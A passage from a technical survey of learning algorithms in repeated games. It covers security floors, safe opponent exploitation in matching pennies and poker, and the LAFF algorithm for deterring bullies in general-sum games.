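| Prisoner's Dilemma, either player | 4.33 | 1 | 1 to 3 |

In the first two rows, the outsider's favourite outcome is also good for the learner, so even a selfish and very capable outsider has reason to help. In the other two rows, the outsider's favourite outcome leaves the learner with exactly its security value. Atakan and Ekmekci use the term "strictly conflicting interests" for games in which the best reply to the leader's commitment gives the leader the most it could reasonably get and leaves the follower at its minimum. Chicken is a standard example. The Stackelberg game with Column as the learner also belongs to this category if Row can mix its actions, although it looks like a game of mutual benefit when Row can only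 commit to Up or Down.

When interests are only partly aligned, the result depends on the commitment the outsider chooses. An outsider that cares about the learner's payoff may choose a generous one. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, design such an agent to play with a no-regret learner from a population whose members cooperate well with each other. The agent first uses records of past games to imitate a member of that population until the pair settles into a good pattern of play. It then commits to a mixed strategy for the rest of the game, chosen so that the partner's best response earns the partner at least as much on average as that pattern did.

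Such a commitment always exists. For each action the partner played in the early rounds, the agent calculates how often it used each of its own actions when the partner played that action. If the agent now commits to those frequencies, the partner can earn as much as before by repeating its action, and perhaps more by switching. The agent picks one of these commitments at random, weighted by how often the partner played the corresponding action. The partner's no-regret property ensures that it will respond well.

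This agent uses the same weakness that an exploiter would, but for the partner's benefit. It needs to know more than the partner's learning rule. Loftin and colleagues prove that if the agent fails to imitate the population's opening moves, it may never find out what its partner wants, and in the worst case the partner loses everything it could have gained. The number of past games needed to imitate the opening grows exponentially with the opening's length.

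Players also have to agree on who leads. In Littman and Stone's version of Chicken, two Bullies both dare forever and get 1 each, less than the 1.5 that either could guarantee by yielding. According to slides from AT&T Labs-Research on the same experiments, Bully overpowers the other strategies but, unlike Godfather, loses against itself. Two followers can also do badly, as the learners do in the assurance game.

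*Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following* (Knobbout and Vreeswijk, 2011) proposes that a player should try to teach first and follow if that fails. The player begins with a strategy that is nearly optimal against a set of followers. If its average payoff falls too far below what a best response to such a follower would earn, it switches to a strategy that is nearly optimal against a set of teachers. Each strategy must belong to the set of opponents that the other is nearly optimal against, and teaching must guarantee at least as high a payoff as following. When one player keeps teaching and the other keeps following, their play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

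Knobbout and Vreeswijk's algorithm teaches only equilibria of the stage game in which each player uses a single action. This would help in the assurance game, where mutual cooperation is such an equilibrium. It wouldn't help in the Stackelberg game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, because their only equilibria are the outcomes that uninformed players already reach. Knobbout and Vreeswijk also give a game in which teaching is impossible. The row player wants to match the column player's choice but can't influence that choice with promises or threats, because the column player gets 0 whatever happens.

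If both players start by teaching different outcomes, the one that gives up first becomes the follower. Knobbout and Vreeswijk treat the error probability δ as a measure of stubbornness, since it determines how much evidence a player needs before it stops teaching. Patience plays a similar role in economics. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) covers the result that a sufficiently patient player who faces a series of short-lived opponents earns its Stackelberg payoff, because the opponents come to expect the commitment and respond to it. Atakan and Ekmekci note that when two patient players bargain and each might be stubborn, they enter a war of attrition, in which both lose payoff until one gives in.

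## Setting a security floor in adversarial games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players have nothing to coordinate on, so the 2007 reply relies only on the security value. The learner needs a strategy that guarantees this value and a rule for when to play it.

### Computing and enforcing the floor

A learner can find its maxmin strategy by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Let xᵢ be the probability that the learner plays action i, and u(i, j) its payoff when the opponent plays j. The program is:

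maximise v

subject to Σᵢ xᵢ · u(i, j) ≥ v for every opponent action j, with Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0

One constraint per opponent action is enough, because any mixture of those actions gives the learner a weighted average of their separate payoffs. In the Stackelberg game, let y be the probability that Column plays Left. Column's constraints are 2(1 − y) ≥ v if Row plays Up and y ≥ v if Row plays Down. The largest v that satisfies both is 2/3, at y = 2/3. With more players, the program needs a constraint for every combination of the others' actions.

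This floor is especially strong in two-player zero-sum games. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest payoff any algorithm can guarantee the learner is also the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the learner to, and both equal the learner's equilibrium payoff. An outsider that knows the learner is playing its maxmin strategy can't profit from that knowledge.

*A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* (2024) describes maxmin play as an extreme form of risk aversion. Maxmin play also wins little from weak opponents. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) reran the programs from the first international rock-paper-scissors programming competition, and the player that randomised evenly, the maxmin strategy in this game, came 20th out of 25.

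Most learners therefore aim for more than the security value and keep the maxmin strategy as a fallback. A simple override tracks the average payoff and switches to maxmin when the average falls more than ε below the security value. But noise in the payoffs can trigger the switch even when the opponent isn't exploiting the learner. In matching pennies, a learner that tosses a fair coin can't be exploited, yet its average after 100 rounds is below −0.05 about 31% of the time. The learner can remove this noise by recording its mixed strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's actual action, which is exactly 0 every round for the coin-tossing learner.

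The designer also has to decide whether the learner may switch back from maxmin. Suppose the learner is fully predictable except when it plays maxmin, and resumes its usual play whenever its average payoff has recovered to −0.05. It loses a round, tosses coins for about 19 rounds, loses another, and so on, losing an average of 0.05 per round throughout the game. This still satisfies safety with ε = 0.05. A permanent switch to maxmin would stop the loss, but the learner could no longer exploit an opponent's later mistakes.

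### What the opening rounds cost

The override can't recover what the learner has already lost, because maxmin play earns only the security value against a competent opponent. Suppose an opponent outside the target class predicts the learner's every move in the first 1,000 rounds of matching pennies and wins 1 point each time. If the learner then tosses a coin for the rest of a 100,000-round game, its expected average loss is 0.01 per round, but if the game ends after 1,000 rounds, its average loss is 1, the worst result possible.

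Powers and colleagues give 2τ/ε as the number of further rounds needed to absorb an experimentation period of τ rounds. When ε = 0.05, a period of 10,000 rounds therefore takes another 400,000 rounds to absorb. Payoffs in matching pennies span 2 points instead of the proof's 1, so this ε allows a loss of 0.1 points per round.

A smaller ε also lengthens the experimentation period. The signal in PCM(S) grows with 1/ε², so the further wait grows at least as fast as 1/ε³. Halving ε makes that wait at least eight times as long.

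Powers and colleagues tested PCM(S) in shorter games. In four-player games, it averaged 0.259 over the last tenth of runs of 5,000 rounds and 0.272 over the last tenth of runs of 200,000. It therefore seems to do nearly as well late in a short run as late in a long one, but these averages leave out the opening losses.

An outsider can win every round of 100 separate 1,000-round matches if the learner restarts each match with the same predictable opening and that opening lasts the whole match. A large total number of rounds therefore doesn't help a user who plays them as short matches.

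### A risk budget for every round

McCracken and Bowling's method limits the expected loss from the first round onward. They call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is at most ε below the security value, whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, showing heads with probability h risks an expected loss of |2h − 1| per round, so the 0.1-safe strategies are those with h between 0.45 and 0.55.

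Their algorithm, safe policy selection, takes any model of the opponent and plays the ε-safe strategy that does best against it. After each round it updates the budget ε:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + f(t+1) + V(t) − r*

Here r* is the security value, and V(t) is the expected payoff of the learner's mixed strategy against the opponent's actual move in round t. The function f adds a small allowance each round. McCracken and Bowling use ε(1) = β and f(t) = β/t, where β is the gap between r* and the worst payoff in the game.

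In matching pennies β is 1. Suppose an outsider predicts the learner perfectly:

1. The budget starts at 1, so the learner may show heads for certain. It loses 1 point, and the new budget is 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2.
2. The learner may now show heads with probability at most 3/4. It loses 1/2 on average, and the budget becomes 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/3.
3. In each later round t, the learner can lose at most 1/t on average, and its play moves steadily towards a fair coin.

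If the learner predicts correctly in the first round instead, its budget rises to 2.5 and no longer restricts its play.

The learner never risks more than its budget, so the budget can't become negative. The total expected shortfall is therefore at most the sum of the allowances, β(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T). With β = 1, that is about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds and 12.1 over 100,000.

The proof holds for any sequence of opponent moves, whether they come from one opponent or many. A user who carries the budget over from match to match can therefore lose at most 12.1 points in expectation over 100 matches of 1,000 rounds, while one who resets it each match can lose about 749.

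The guarantee does not protect winnings. An outsider can lose on purpose for a while, let the budget grow, and then win back the points it lost, but no more than that, apart from the allowances.

McCracken and Bowling tested the method on the competition's 24 opponent-modelling programs. Each program played 1,000 games against every other entrant, and the researchers repeated the tournament 50 times. They then fitted one program at a time with safe policy selection, and separately with Hedge, which learned how often to follow the program and how often to randomise evenly. Some of the total scores were:

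| Program | Original rank | Unmodified | With safe policy selection | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 1 | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| RussRocker4 | 11 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| ZQ Bot | 21 | −260 | 1,742 | 1,127 |
| Peterbot | 25 | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

Safe policy selection significantly raised the scores of 15 programs and significantly lowered none. RussRocker4's average result against Iocaine Powder improved from −519 to −14, while its win over the weak Knucklehead hardly changed, from 477 to 478. (A loss of 14 can exceed the bound of 7.5 because the bound applies to the expected loss.)

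There were exceptions. Knucklehead's winnings against Peterbot, for example, fell from 803 to 279, possibly because the small changes in Knucklehead's play made Peterbot react differently.

Hedge raised 12 scores significantly but lowered five, all of them for strong programs. Its regret bound for 1,000 games and two options is about 37 points, compared with 7.5 for safe policy selection. But Hedge also guarantees a result nearly as good as following the opponent model throughout, which safe policy selection does not.

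None of the opponents in these tournaments had been written to exploit the modified programs. For an informed outsider, the evidence is the proof.

### Hedging against a wrong model

Safe policy selection has to search all ε-safe strategies, which is practical in rock-paper-scissors but not in poker. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduces an alternative for larger games.

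They first measured how a best response to one opponent performs against others. They used two-player limit Texas hold'em and counted winnings in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet. A player that always folds loses 750 millibets per hand. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 per hand against it, but lost between 305 and 701 against each of the other seven opponents. A near-equilibrium program lost to none of them but won only 93 from A60.

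Even small errors in the opponent model substantially reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long their equilibrium computation had run. The response designed for one won 75 per hand against the other, about 30% less than the 106 won by the response designed for that second program.

Johanson and colleagues' solution, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the learner. The learner plays an equilibrium strategy of this modified game. At p = 0 that strategy is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. For every p above 0, there is some ε for which it is a best response to the model among all ε-safe strategies. Standard equilibrium solvers can compute it, and in these experiments the computation took less than a day.

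Against two poker programs, the learner could become far less exploitable by giving up a little of its winnings. How favourable this trade is depends on the game. In matching pennies, suppose the learner wins by matching and the model predicts heads 80% of the time. Showing heads with probability h earns 0.6(2h − 1) on average if the model is right and risks losing 2h − 1 if it is wrong, so every extra 0.6 points of expected winnings puts a full point at risk. If p is the assumed probability that the opponent follows the model, the restricted Nash response tosses a fair coin when p is below 0.625 and always shows heads when p is above it.

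A fixed p also puts no limit on the total loss. A strategy that risks 0.05 points per round can lose 50 points in 1,000 rounds and 5,000 in 100,000. The designer needs a rule for reducing the risk after losses.

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* builds a set of strategies that contains the opponent's strategy with high probability. The learner's expected payoff then stays above the minimax payoff with high probability, and after observing enough of the opponent's play, the learner exploits it. The method was also tried on a robot learning to return table-tennis serves. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, note that the learner falls back to minimax if its opponent isn't predictable.

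### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Safe policy selection may still lose a few points. Ganzfried and Sandholm removed even this loss in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, summarise and extend. The learner starts with a budget k of zero and updates it after every round:

k(t+1) = k(t) + u(σₜ, τₜ) − v

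Here v is the value of the zero-sum game, σₜ is the learner's mixed strategy, and τₜ is the most damaging opponent strategy consistent with the move the learner observed. In a simple matrix game, τₜ is just that move. In poker, the learner has to assume the opponent would have played as well as possible wherever its choices weren't visible. The learner only plays strategies whose worst-case expected loss is at most k.

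This is the update of safe policy selection without the allowance f. The budget can grow only if the opponent makes a mistake that gives the learner more than the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such mistakes gifts. Safe exploitation is possible only if the learner has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response.

In ordinary matching pennies, this condition never holds. The learner's only equilibrium strategy is to play heads and tails with equal probability, and every opponent strategy earns 0 against it. The budget therefore stays at zero, so the learner can't safely exploit even an opponent that always shows heads. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors, where safe policy selection won thousands of points by risking 7.5 per match.

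In a version of matching pennies with a bad third move, the opponent may also pass, which gives the learner half a point whatever the learner shows. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, tails 20% and passes 20%, a coin-tossing learner earns 0.1 per round, all of it from passes. After one pass the budget is 0.5, so the learner may show heads with probability 3/4. After two passes in a row it may show heads for certain, which earns 0.5 per round against this opponent. If the opponent switches to tails, it can win back at most what the learner has gained.

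Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ in how soon they use the budget. RWYWE (risk what you've won in expectation) risks whatever is available each round. BEFEWP plays the best equilibrium strategy until the budget covers the full risk of a best response. Against the passing opponent, it would wait until the budget reached 1 before showing heads every time.

The rules have very different worst cases in matching pennies:

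| Rule | Largest expected loss in 1,000 rounds | In 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent switch to maxmin after a predictable 1,000-round opening | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed risk of 0.05 per round | 50 | 5,000 |
| Safe policy selection | 7.5 | 12.1 |
| Risking only gifts | 0 | 0 |

Under the last rule, an informed outsider cannot profit in expectation from a two-player zero-sum game, however short the match. A user can still be unlucky, since the total over 1,000 rounds of coin-tossing typically varies by about 32 points either way.

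### When the equilibrium is only approximate

These rules need the exact value of the game and at least one exact equilibrium strategy. Neither is available in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Designers instead solve a simplified version that groups similar hands and bet sizes, then translate the solution back to the full game. This produces an approximate equilibrium strategy that a good enough opponent can beat.

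Jeary and Turrini replace v with v′, the worst expected payoff of the learner's starting strategy. Their algorithm, EEFEWP, begins with a budget of zero. Each round, it computes a best response to its model of the opponent and checks how far below v′ that response's payoff could fall. The learner plays the response if the budget covers this amount and the starting strategy otherwise. The algorithm then updates the budget as before, with v′ in place of v.

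The floor is now lower. Suppose the game is worth 0 and the starting strategy can lose up to 0.05 per round. An opponent that makes no mistakes and breaks even adds 0.05 to the budget each round, so after 20 rounds the learner may risk 1 point. The learner can lose up to 0.05 per round forever, measured against the true value of the game.

Finding v′ also requires computing a best response to the starting strategy in the full game. Johanson and colleagues considered this intractable even for limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ states. In a larger game such as no-limit hold'em, a designer may therefore have to estimate the floor.

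*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the traditional definition of safety is too strict, because even strategies that do not try to exploit anyone are often exploitable. It instead proposes adaptation safety, which requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the learner more exploitable.

### Floors in general-sum games

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a selfish opponent and a hostile one may play differently, and protection against one can be expensive against the other.

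In Damer and Gini's version of the Traveller's Dilemma, for example, both players name a number from 1 to 10 and receive the lower of the two. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets an extra point and the other loses a point. Naming 1 guarantees the learner its security value of 1. Naming 10 could leave it with 0, but a selfish opponent that expects 10 will name 9 or 10, which gives the learner 8 or 10. A learner that names 1 to avoid risking one point therefore gets at least seven points less against such an opponent, if the opponent also names 1.

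Safe policy selection can also restrict the learner too little. Damer and Gini describe games in which the opponent has a punishing move that gives the learner the same bad result whatever the learner does. Every strategy then has the same worst case, so even a budget of zero allows an unguarded best response to the learner's model of the opponent. A budget of zero also lets the learner yield forever in Chicken.

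Damer and Gini's Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS) uses separate settings for the two dangers. The learner assumes that with probability w the opponent will follow the prediction p, and that otherwise it will best-respond to the learner's mixed strategy s. A risk factor r limits the worst case. For each opponent action m, the learner solves a linear program:

maximise w · U₁(s, p) + (1 − w) · U₁(s, m)

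subject to m being a best response to s, and U₁(s, m′) ≥ SV − r for every opponent action m′

It then plays the best of the resulting strategies. The first constraint is the one used to compute the Stackelberg value, and the second is the security floor.

Damer and Gini illustrate the trade-off with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves give both players a bonus and others cost both a penalty. The security value is 0. The prediction is that the opponent will play rock, and r is 1.5, which permits any strategy. If w is below 0.6, the learner plays Spock (which beats rock) 60% of the time and scissors 40%. This earns 0.7 whether the opponent follows the prediction or best-responds. If w is above 0.6, the learner always plays Spock, which earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and −0.5 against a best-responding opponent. Switching to Spock alone therefore gains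 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses 1.2 against a best response, and these balance at w = 0.6.

The mixed strategy gives the learner 0.7 only if the opponent plays rock. The opponent earns 0.3 from either rock or paper, and if it chooses paper, the learner gets −0.1. Playing Spock 59% of the time makes rock strictly better for the opponent and lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.02.

During play, the learner sets r using the update rule from safe policy selection. It estimates w by comparing how well the prediction and a noisy best response each explain the opponent's past moves.

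In 100-round matches of the five-move game, RSRS took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a best-responding opponent and then did well against it, while safe policy selection earned only the security value. Against an opponent that always chose the most harmful move, both soon settled on the maxmin strategy. In the Traveller's Dilemma, safe policy selection gradually lowered its claim to 1 against the best-responding opponent, while the Stackelberg-based methods again did well.

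Another opponent watched for 50 rounds, then best-responded to what it had seen. By then the learner had built up a large risk budget and was confident that its opponent wasn't best-responding, so it adjusted slowly. The strongest opponents in these tests knew the learner's mixed strategy in every round but optimised only for that round. An outsider that planned ahead could try to deliberately build up the learner's budget and confidence. Damer and Gini leave performance guarantees for their estimate of w to future work.

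### Learning about an opponent within a safety budget

A learner must find an opponent's weaknesses before it can exploit them, and the search may be risky. In poker, players who fold don't show their cards, so ordinary play can hide the mistakes the learner could exploit. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) calculates how much a learner can find out without lowering its security floor too far.

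Suppose two opponents are each equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand when facing a bet. The first folds 20% of its strong hands and 60% of its weak ones, while the second folds 60% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones. Both fold 40% of the time, so the public record looks the same, although the best replies differ. A learner that counts only hands with visible cards leaves out every fold, and more data of this kind won't correct the resulting error.

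The learner can get around this by never folding, so that it sees the opponent's cards whenever the opponent doesn't fold. Because it knows how often strong hands are dealt, it can then estimate how many the opponent folded. If it expects 50 strong hands in 100 and sees 40 at the showdown, the opponent must have folded about 10 of them.

Such probing may require moves that a careful player would avoid. Let ρ be the amount per hand by which the learner is willing to lower its guaranteed payoff. Guo defines the safe observation capacity κ of a decision point as the highest rate at which the learner can bring about that decision while staying within ρ. The rate depends only on the learner's play and the deal. Under certain conditions, estimating the opponent's behaviour there to within ±ε takes a number of hands proportional to

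1 / (κ · π · ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors, where π is the chance that the opponent does its part to reach the decision and doesn't fold. If κ is 0.01, π is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, this comes to 80,000 hands before constants. Guo also proves a matching lower bound, so a cleverer way of probing can't save much.

Capacity rises with the budget ρ, but each equal increase in ρ adds no more capacity than the one before. If the learner's normal strategy never reaches the decision, capacity is proportional to ρ when ρ is small, so halving ρ doubles the number of hands needed.

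Guo tested the method in simplified poker endgames with a million hands per run and ρ set to half an ante per hand. Against an opponent that folded too often on the final betting round, the learner could prove a gain of 0.485 antes per hand over its starting guarantee using public data alone. Probing raised the provable gain to 0.692 and the actual gain from 0.688 to 0.810, close to the maximum of 0.828 for that floor. With a tighter budget of 0.1, the provable gain was 0.271 with probing and 0.174 with public data alone.

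In another endgame, the opponent's public behaviour was identical to normal play. From public data alone, the learner could not prove a payoff above its starting guarantee of −0.065, however many hands it saw. With probing, it detected the opponent in all 30 runs, raised no false alarms in 30 control runs, and proved a payoff of 0.655. The best safe strategy could have earned 0.815.

The floor in these experiments holds against any opponent, but the estimates assume one that never changes its strategy. An informed outsider could fold too often while the learner collects data, then stop once the learner begins to exploit this. The learner's expected payoff could then be as much as ρ (half an ante at the main setting) below its starting guarantee on every hand.

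## Discouraging exploitation where the security value is too low

Guaranteeing the learner its security value works well in zero-sum games because the learner has no fair claim to more. In other games, the players can gain by cooperating, and an opponent can take nearly all of that gain while still leaving the learner its security value. To protect its share, the learner has to make such exploitation unprofitable for the opponent.

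### Why a safe learner invites a Bully

In DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of Chicken, a Bully that always dares earns 1 against a learner that yields. The learner gets only its security value of 0.25, below the fair value of 0.625. A safety override can't help, because the maxmin strategy is also to yield.

The learner can make bullying less profitable only by daring some of the time. If it yields in a share q of the rounds, the Bully averages q and the learner averages 0.25q. To hold the Bully to 0.625, the learner can yield in at most 62.5% of the rounds, which leaves it with about 0.156, or 0.094 below its security value. Even the effective deterrent that reduces the learner's payoff least therefore breaks the safety guarantee for any ε smaller than 0.094.

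### Learning equilibrium

*Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the learning equilibrium, which Powers and colleagues showed to be incompatible with safety. Many learning algorithms reach an equilibrium of the stage game if every player runs them, but a player may still gain by switching to a different algorithm. Tennenholtz (2012) explains in *Robust Learning Equilibrium* that a learning equilibrium rules out such gains in every game of the class that the players might face.

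With DiGiovanni and Tewari's payoffs, the 2007 argument about Chicken also gives a number. Against constant daring, a learner that is safe up to ε must average at least 0.25 − ε, so it has to yield in a share of at least 1 − 4ε of the rounds. Either user can therefore get at least 1 − 4ε by switching to "always dare". In a learning equilibrium, both must already be earning that much. But the two payoffs in Chicken never add up to more than 1.25, so

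2(1 − 4ε) ≤ 1.25

and ε must be at least 0.094. Safety requires the guarantee to hold for every positive ε, so the two properties are incompatible.

Brafman and Tennenholtz nevertheless prove that learning equilibria exist in repeated games with perfect monitoring, where players can see each other's actions and payoffs. They also require the algorithms to reach the desired payoff, and make deviation irrational, within a polynomial number of rounds. *Efficient learning equilibrium* gives a version that maximises the players' total payoff, and shows that an efficient learning equilibrium doesn't always exist under imperfect monitoring. These results don't contradict the 2007 argument, because a learning equilibrium doesn't require safety. A player may threaten to punish a deviation in a way that would also hurt itself, and if the threat works, the player never has to carry it out.

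The threat can still do harm if a player deviates by accident. Tennenholtz therefore defines a robust learning equilibrium, in which the algorithms recover after some players fail to follow them for a limited time.

### What LAFF promises

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), that gives up some safety to discourage bullies. In their setting, both players know all the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. Every round, the players see a public random signal, which they can use as a shared coin toss to decide who dares.

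LAFF has a separate benchmark for each of three classes of opponents:

- *Bounded Memory* opponents follow a fixed rule that depends on the last K rounds and gives every action a positive probability. The benchmark is the average payoff of a best response.
- *Followers* learn a best response once LAFF settles on a fixed strategy, provided that this response pays them enough. DiGiovanni and Tewari consider two extremes. Some followers accept any bargain, and the benchmark is then the most that LAFF can get from a bargain it can enforce. Others insist on their egalitarian share, and the benchmark is then LAFF's own egalitarian share.
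- *Adversarial* opponents can do anything, including reacting to LAFF's current mixed strategy. The benchmark is the security value.

To enforce a bargain, LAFF must be able to punish a deviation within its memory of K rounds. Let u₂ be the opponent's average payoff under the bargain, SV₂ its security value, and r the most it can gain in one round by deviating. The bargain is ε-enforceable if

K · u₂ ≥ K · SV₂ + r + ε

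The left side is what the opponent earns by complying for K rounds. The right side is what it earns by deviating once and then receiving its security value for K rounds, plus a margin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and each round of punishment lowers its payoff by 2. One round therefore only makes the opponent indifferent, so LAFF needs two.

Chicken needs no punishment because an opponent that ignores the coin already loses at least 0.25. If the coin assigns the learner to dare, an opponent that also dares gets 0 instead of 0.25. If it assigns the learner to yield, an opponent that also yields gets 0.5 instead of 1.

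### How LAFF chooses its strategy

LAFF switches between four strategies, which DiGiovanni and Tewari call experts.

The Conditional Follower learns a best response by Q-learning. It regularly compares its average payoff with a fairness threshold V, allowing for the losses expected during learning. If the average is too low, it switches to the Egalitarian Leader.

The Egalitarian Leader plays its half of the egalitarian solution. If the opponent deviates, the Leader holds it to its security value for just enough rounds to make the deviation unprofitable. When the Leader takes over mid-game, it first gives the opponent a few rounds to see the new offer, so that it doesn't punish moves made before the offer existed.

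The Bully Leader works the same way but enforces the bargain that is best for LAFF. LAFF will therefore exploit an opponent that accepts anything.

The Conditional Maximin expert plays the maxmin strategy, but if the opponent earns more than about its egalitarian share, the expert switches to the Egalitarian Leader for the rest of the game.

LAFF tries the experts in descending order of how much they could earn, so it abandons an ambitious target only after testing it. At the end of each epoch of H rounds, it compares the current expert's average payoff with a target and moves to the next expert if the average is below the target by more than a statistical margin. The margin shrinks as the trial gets longer.

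With V set to 0.625, this is what would happen in a long enough game of Chicken against a Bully that always dares:

| Expert | Target | LAFF's play | LAFF's average | Bully's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Follower | 1 | Learns to yield, then follows the coin | 0.25, then 0.125 | 1, then 0.5 |
| Bully Leader | 1 | Dares | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional Follower | 0.625 | Follows the coin | 0.125 | 0.5 |
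| Egalitarian Leader | 0.625 | Follows the coin | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Conditional Follower | 0.25 | Follows the coin | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Conditional Maximin | None | Yields, then follows the coin | 0.25, then 0.125 | 1, then 0.5 |

The Conditional Follower remembers that it has detected exploitation, so it follows the coin from the start when its turn comes again. In the end the Bully averages 0.5, but it could get 0.625 by following the coin too. (Strictly, a player that always dares is outside the Bounded Memory class, since it never yields. A Bully that yields very occasionally is inside it and fares about the same.)

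Against a Bully, LAFF gets half of its security value, so the deterrent is worthwhile only if enough users respond to it. Suppose a share f of the users who would otherwise run a Bully choose to cooperate because they know about LAFF. LAFF then averages 0.625f + 0.125(1 − f) against this group, while a learner that yields averages 0.25. LAFF does better if f is above one quarter. Against a program that nobody will revise, f is zero and LAFF gets 0.125 less per round than a learner that yields.

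### The theorem and its exclusions

A learner is non-exploitable if a Bounded Memory opponent can't hold it below its fair value and still average more than the opponent's own egalitarian share, E₂, in the long run. For LAFF, DiGiovanni and Tewari set the learner's fair value at V − η, where η is a margin for error. T is the number of rounds.

Their theorem has two parts. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, LAFF's total shortfall from its benchmark is at most of the order

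(S · A · log(T²/δ))^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

where A is the number of actions and S is the number of states, or distinct recent histories. This grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, LAFF is also non-exploitable, provided that it can enforce some egalitarian solution.

The first part requires LAFF not to get stuck with the wrong expert. If LAFF stays with an expert whose target is above the benchmark, it must be earning nearly that target, so it cannot fall far short of the benchmark. If it reaches the expert designed for its opponent, that expert earns enough to pass every later test, and LAFF keeps it. The remaining risk is that an expert misclassifies a harmless opponent as an exploiter, which the statistical margins make unlikely.

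For the second part, DiGiovanni and Tewari show that LAFF very probably detects an exploiter by about the middle of an epoch, so a fixed share of the game remains. From then on LAFF plays the Egalitarian Leader, against which the opponent's total over τ rounds is at most about

τ · E₂ + 3√(½ τ · log(T/δ))

plus a small constant. With δ = 0.05 and 200,000 rounds, the square-root term allows the opponent less than 0.02 per round above its egalitarian share. The Bully Leader is no easier to exploit. Its bargain gives LAFF at least LAFF's egalitarian share, so by Pareto efficiency it can't give the opponent more than E₂.

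The bound on LAFF's own shortfall is much weaker in games of this length. With two actions per player and K = 1, a state records one of four pairs of actions and one of 16 combinations of signals, so S is 64. If the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, the bound after 200,000 rounds would be 0.26 per round. With K = 2 it would be 0.65, which is more than the entire difference of 0.375 between the fair payoff and the payoff from yielding in Chicken.

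The theorem also excludes some opponents that the 2007 criterion covers. It guarantees that LAFF will achieve a best response to a Bounded Memory opponent only if that response earns at least V. It guarantees the security value only against opponents that would earn less than their egalitarian share, by some margin, if LAFF played maxmin. The opponent's earnings must fall short in this way over every stretch of at least T^(1/4) rounds, which is only about 21 rounds in a game of 200,000. DiGiovanni and Tewari call this restriction necessary because a player who profits from LAFF's maxmin strategy may be exploiting it. LAFF therefore doesn't satisfy safety or targeted optimality in the original sense, so the 2007 argument doesn't prevent it from forming a learning equilibrium.

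If LAFF can't enforce any egalitarian solution, as in matching pennies, the Egalitarian Leader plays maxmin. LAFF then has no way to punish the opponent, and the non-exploitability guarantee doesn't apply.

### The tournament

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF against seven other algorithms and a copy of itself. They used 11 two-player games from six families, with 50 trials per pairing and 200,000 rounds per trial, and set V to LAFF's enforceable egalitarian share. These are some of the average payoffs:

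| First player | Second player | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFF | LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| S++ | S++ | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Bully | Bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Bully | Q-learning | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Bully | S++ | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Bully | LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| M-Qubed | S++ | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| M-Qubed | LAFF | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Replacing Q-learning with LAFF in the second role lowers the Bully's payoff by 0.30 per round and the learner's by 0.14. If the Bully's user then switches to LAFF, the learner's payoff rises from 0.49 to 0.74. On these figures, using LAFF as a deterrent benefits the learner on average if more than 56% of Bully users switch, a much stricter condition than in Chicken alone.

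S++ also switches between leaders and followers, and it cooperates with a copy of itself about as well as LAFF does. But it goes back to following whenever following earns more than leading. In Chicken, insisting against a committed Bully earns 0 and yielding earns 0.25, so an algorithm like this yields. A user who knows that the other side runs S++ can gain by running a Bully or the reinforcement learner M-Qubed instead.

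When one player runs LAFF, the other gains nothing by switching from LAFF to another algorithm in this pool, so two copies of LAFF form a learning equilibrium. But M-Qubed earns almost as much against LAFF in the first role (0.76) as LAFF does (0.77), and none of the competitors was written to exploit LAFF.

Bully paired with Q-learning is also an equilibrium, in either order of roles, because no algorithm in the pool does better than Bully against Q-learning, and Q-learning is the best reply to Bully. Two users could therefore still settle on an unequal arrangement even when LAFF is available. If they fail to agree on who leads, they may both choose Bully and get less than 0.5 each. DiGiovanni and Tewari argue that users would find it easier to coordinate on LAFF, because both can run the same algorithm.

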